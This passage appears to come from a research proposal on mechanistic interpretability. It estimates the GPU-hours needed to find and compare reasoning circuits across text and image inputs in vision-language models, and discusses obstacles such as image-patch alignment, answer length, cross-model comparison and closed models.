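Published figures suggest that the computing would be affordable. According to *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, finding one circuit in a model of up to 8 billion parameters took about 5 hours on a single high-end GPU (graphics processor). Testing ten circuits on ten tasks took about 20 hours per model, or 0.2 hours for each combination. For three models, the estimate is

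- circuits: 3 × 16 × 5 = 240 GPU-hours
- comparisons: 3 × 16² × 0.2 ≈ 154 GPU-hours

The total is about 394 GPU-hours, or about 590 if image prompts take twice as long because pictures add many tokens.

The controls would take more time than the images. Adding four answer-format tasks and a no-reasoning version of every cell would bring the number of circuits to 36. Finding all of them in three models would take 540 hours, and testing each on the 16 reasoning tasks would take another 346. The total of 886 hours excludes the extra time needed for longer image prompts, repeated extractions and the training experiments.

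These figures are rough but plausible. Nikankin and colleagues used 200–300 GPU-hours for all their experiments on three VLMs, covering five tasks in two modalities. That averages about 7 to 10 GPU-hours for each combination of model, task and modality, though on different hardware.

Making the problems may take more effort than running models on them. Nikankin and colleagues checked their generated pictures by hand, because image generators often draw the wrong number of objects. They ended up with 1,524 counting problems in text but at most 383 as images. Drawing the lamps and tiles with a program would avoid wrong counts, but the pictures would look less natural.

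### Obstacles

Image patches don't match words one to one. Nikankin and colleagues ignored position in the data, which could hide a difference if a head does one job at the start of the input and another at the end. Generating the pictures with a program would partly solve this. If lamp 4 always occupies the same patches, researchers can compare those patches as a group with the words "lamp 4". Image circuits are also larger on average, at 15% of components compared with 7% for text, so the study would also have to report results at equal circuit sizes.

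Restricting answers to one digit keeps the circuits comparable but excludes most of what people use reasoning models for. Even when Kisako and colleagues scored complete answers, they used circuits found from the first token. For longer answers, researchers could fix the written steps in advance and find a circuit for each decision, as Nguyen and colleagues did for deduction, but this would multiply the work by the number of decisions.

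Comparing models with different designs is even harder. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method for learning a mapping from one model's components to another's. Mappings learned on one task often worked on others, but how well they worked varied considerably with the training task. A simpler approach is to complete the decision table separately for each model and compare the conclusions.

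The most capable models are closed, so outside researchers can compare their answers but not their circuits. In the tests by van Sprang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in all three forms about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both closed models date from 2025, and their successors are much stronger. If more capable models share more of their mechanisms between text and images, a study of open models with 8 billion parameters would underestimate how much the most capable models share. The companies that develop the closed models could run the same 16 cells internally.
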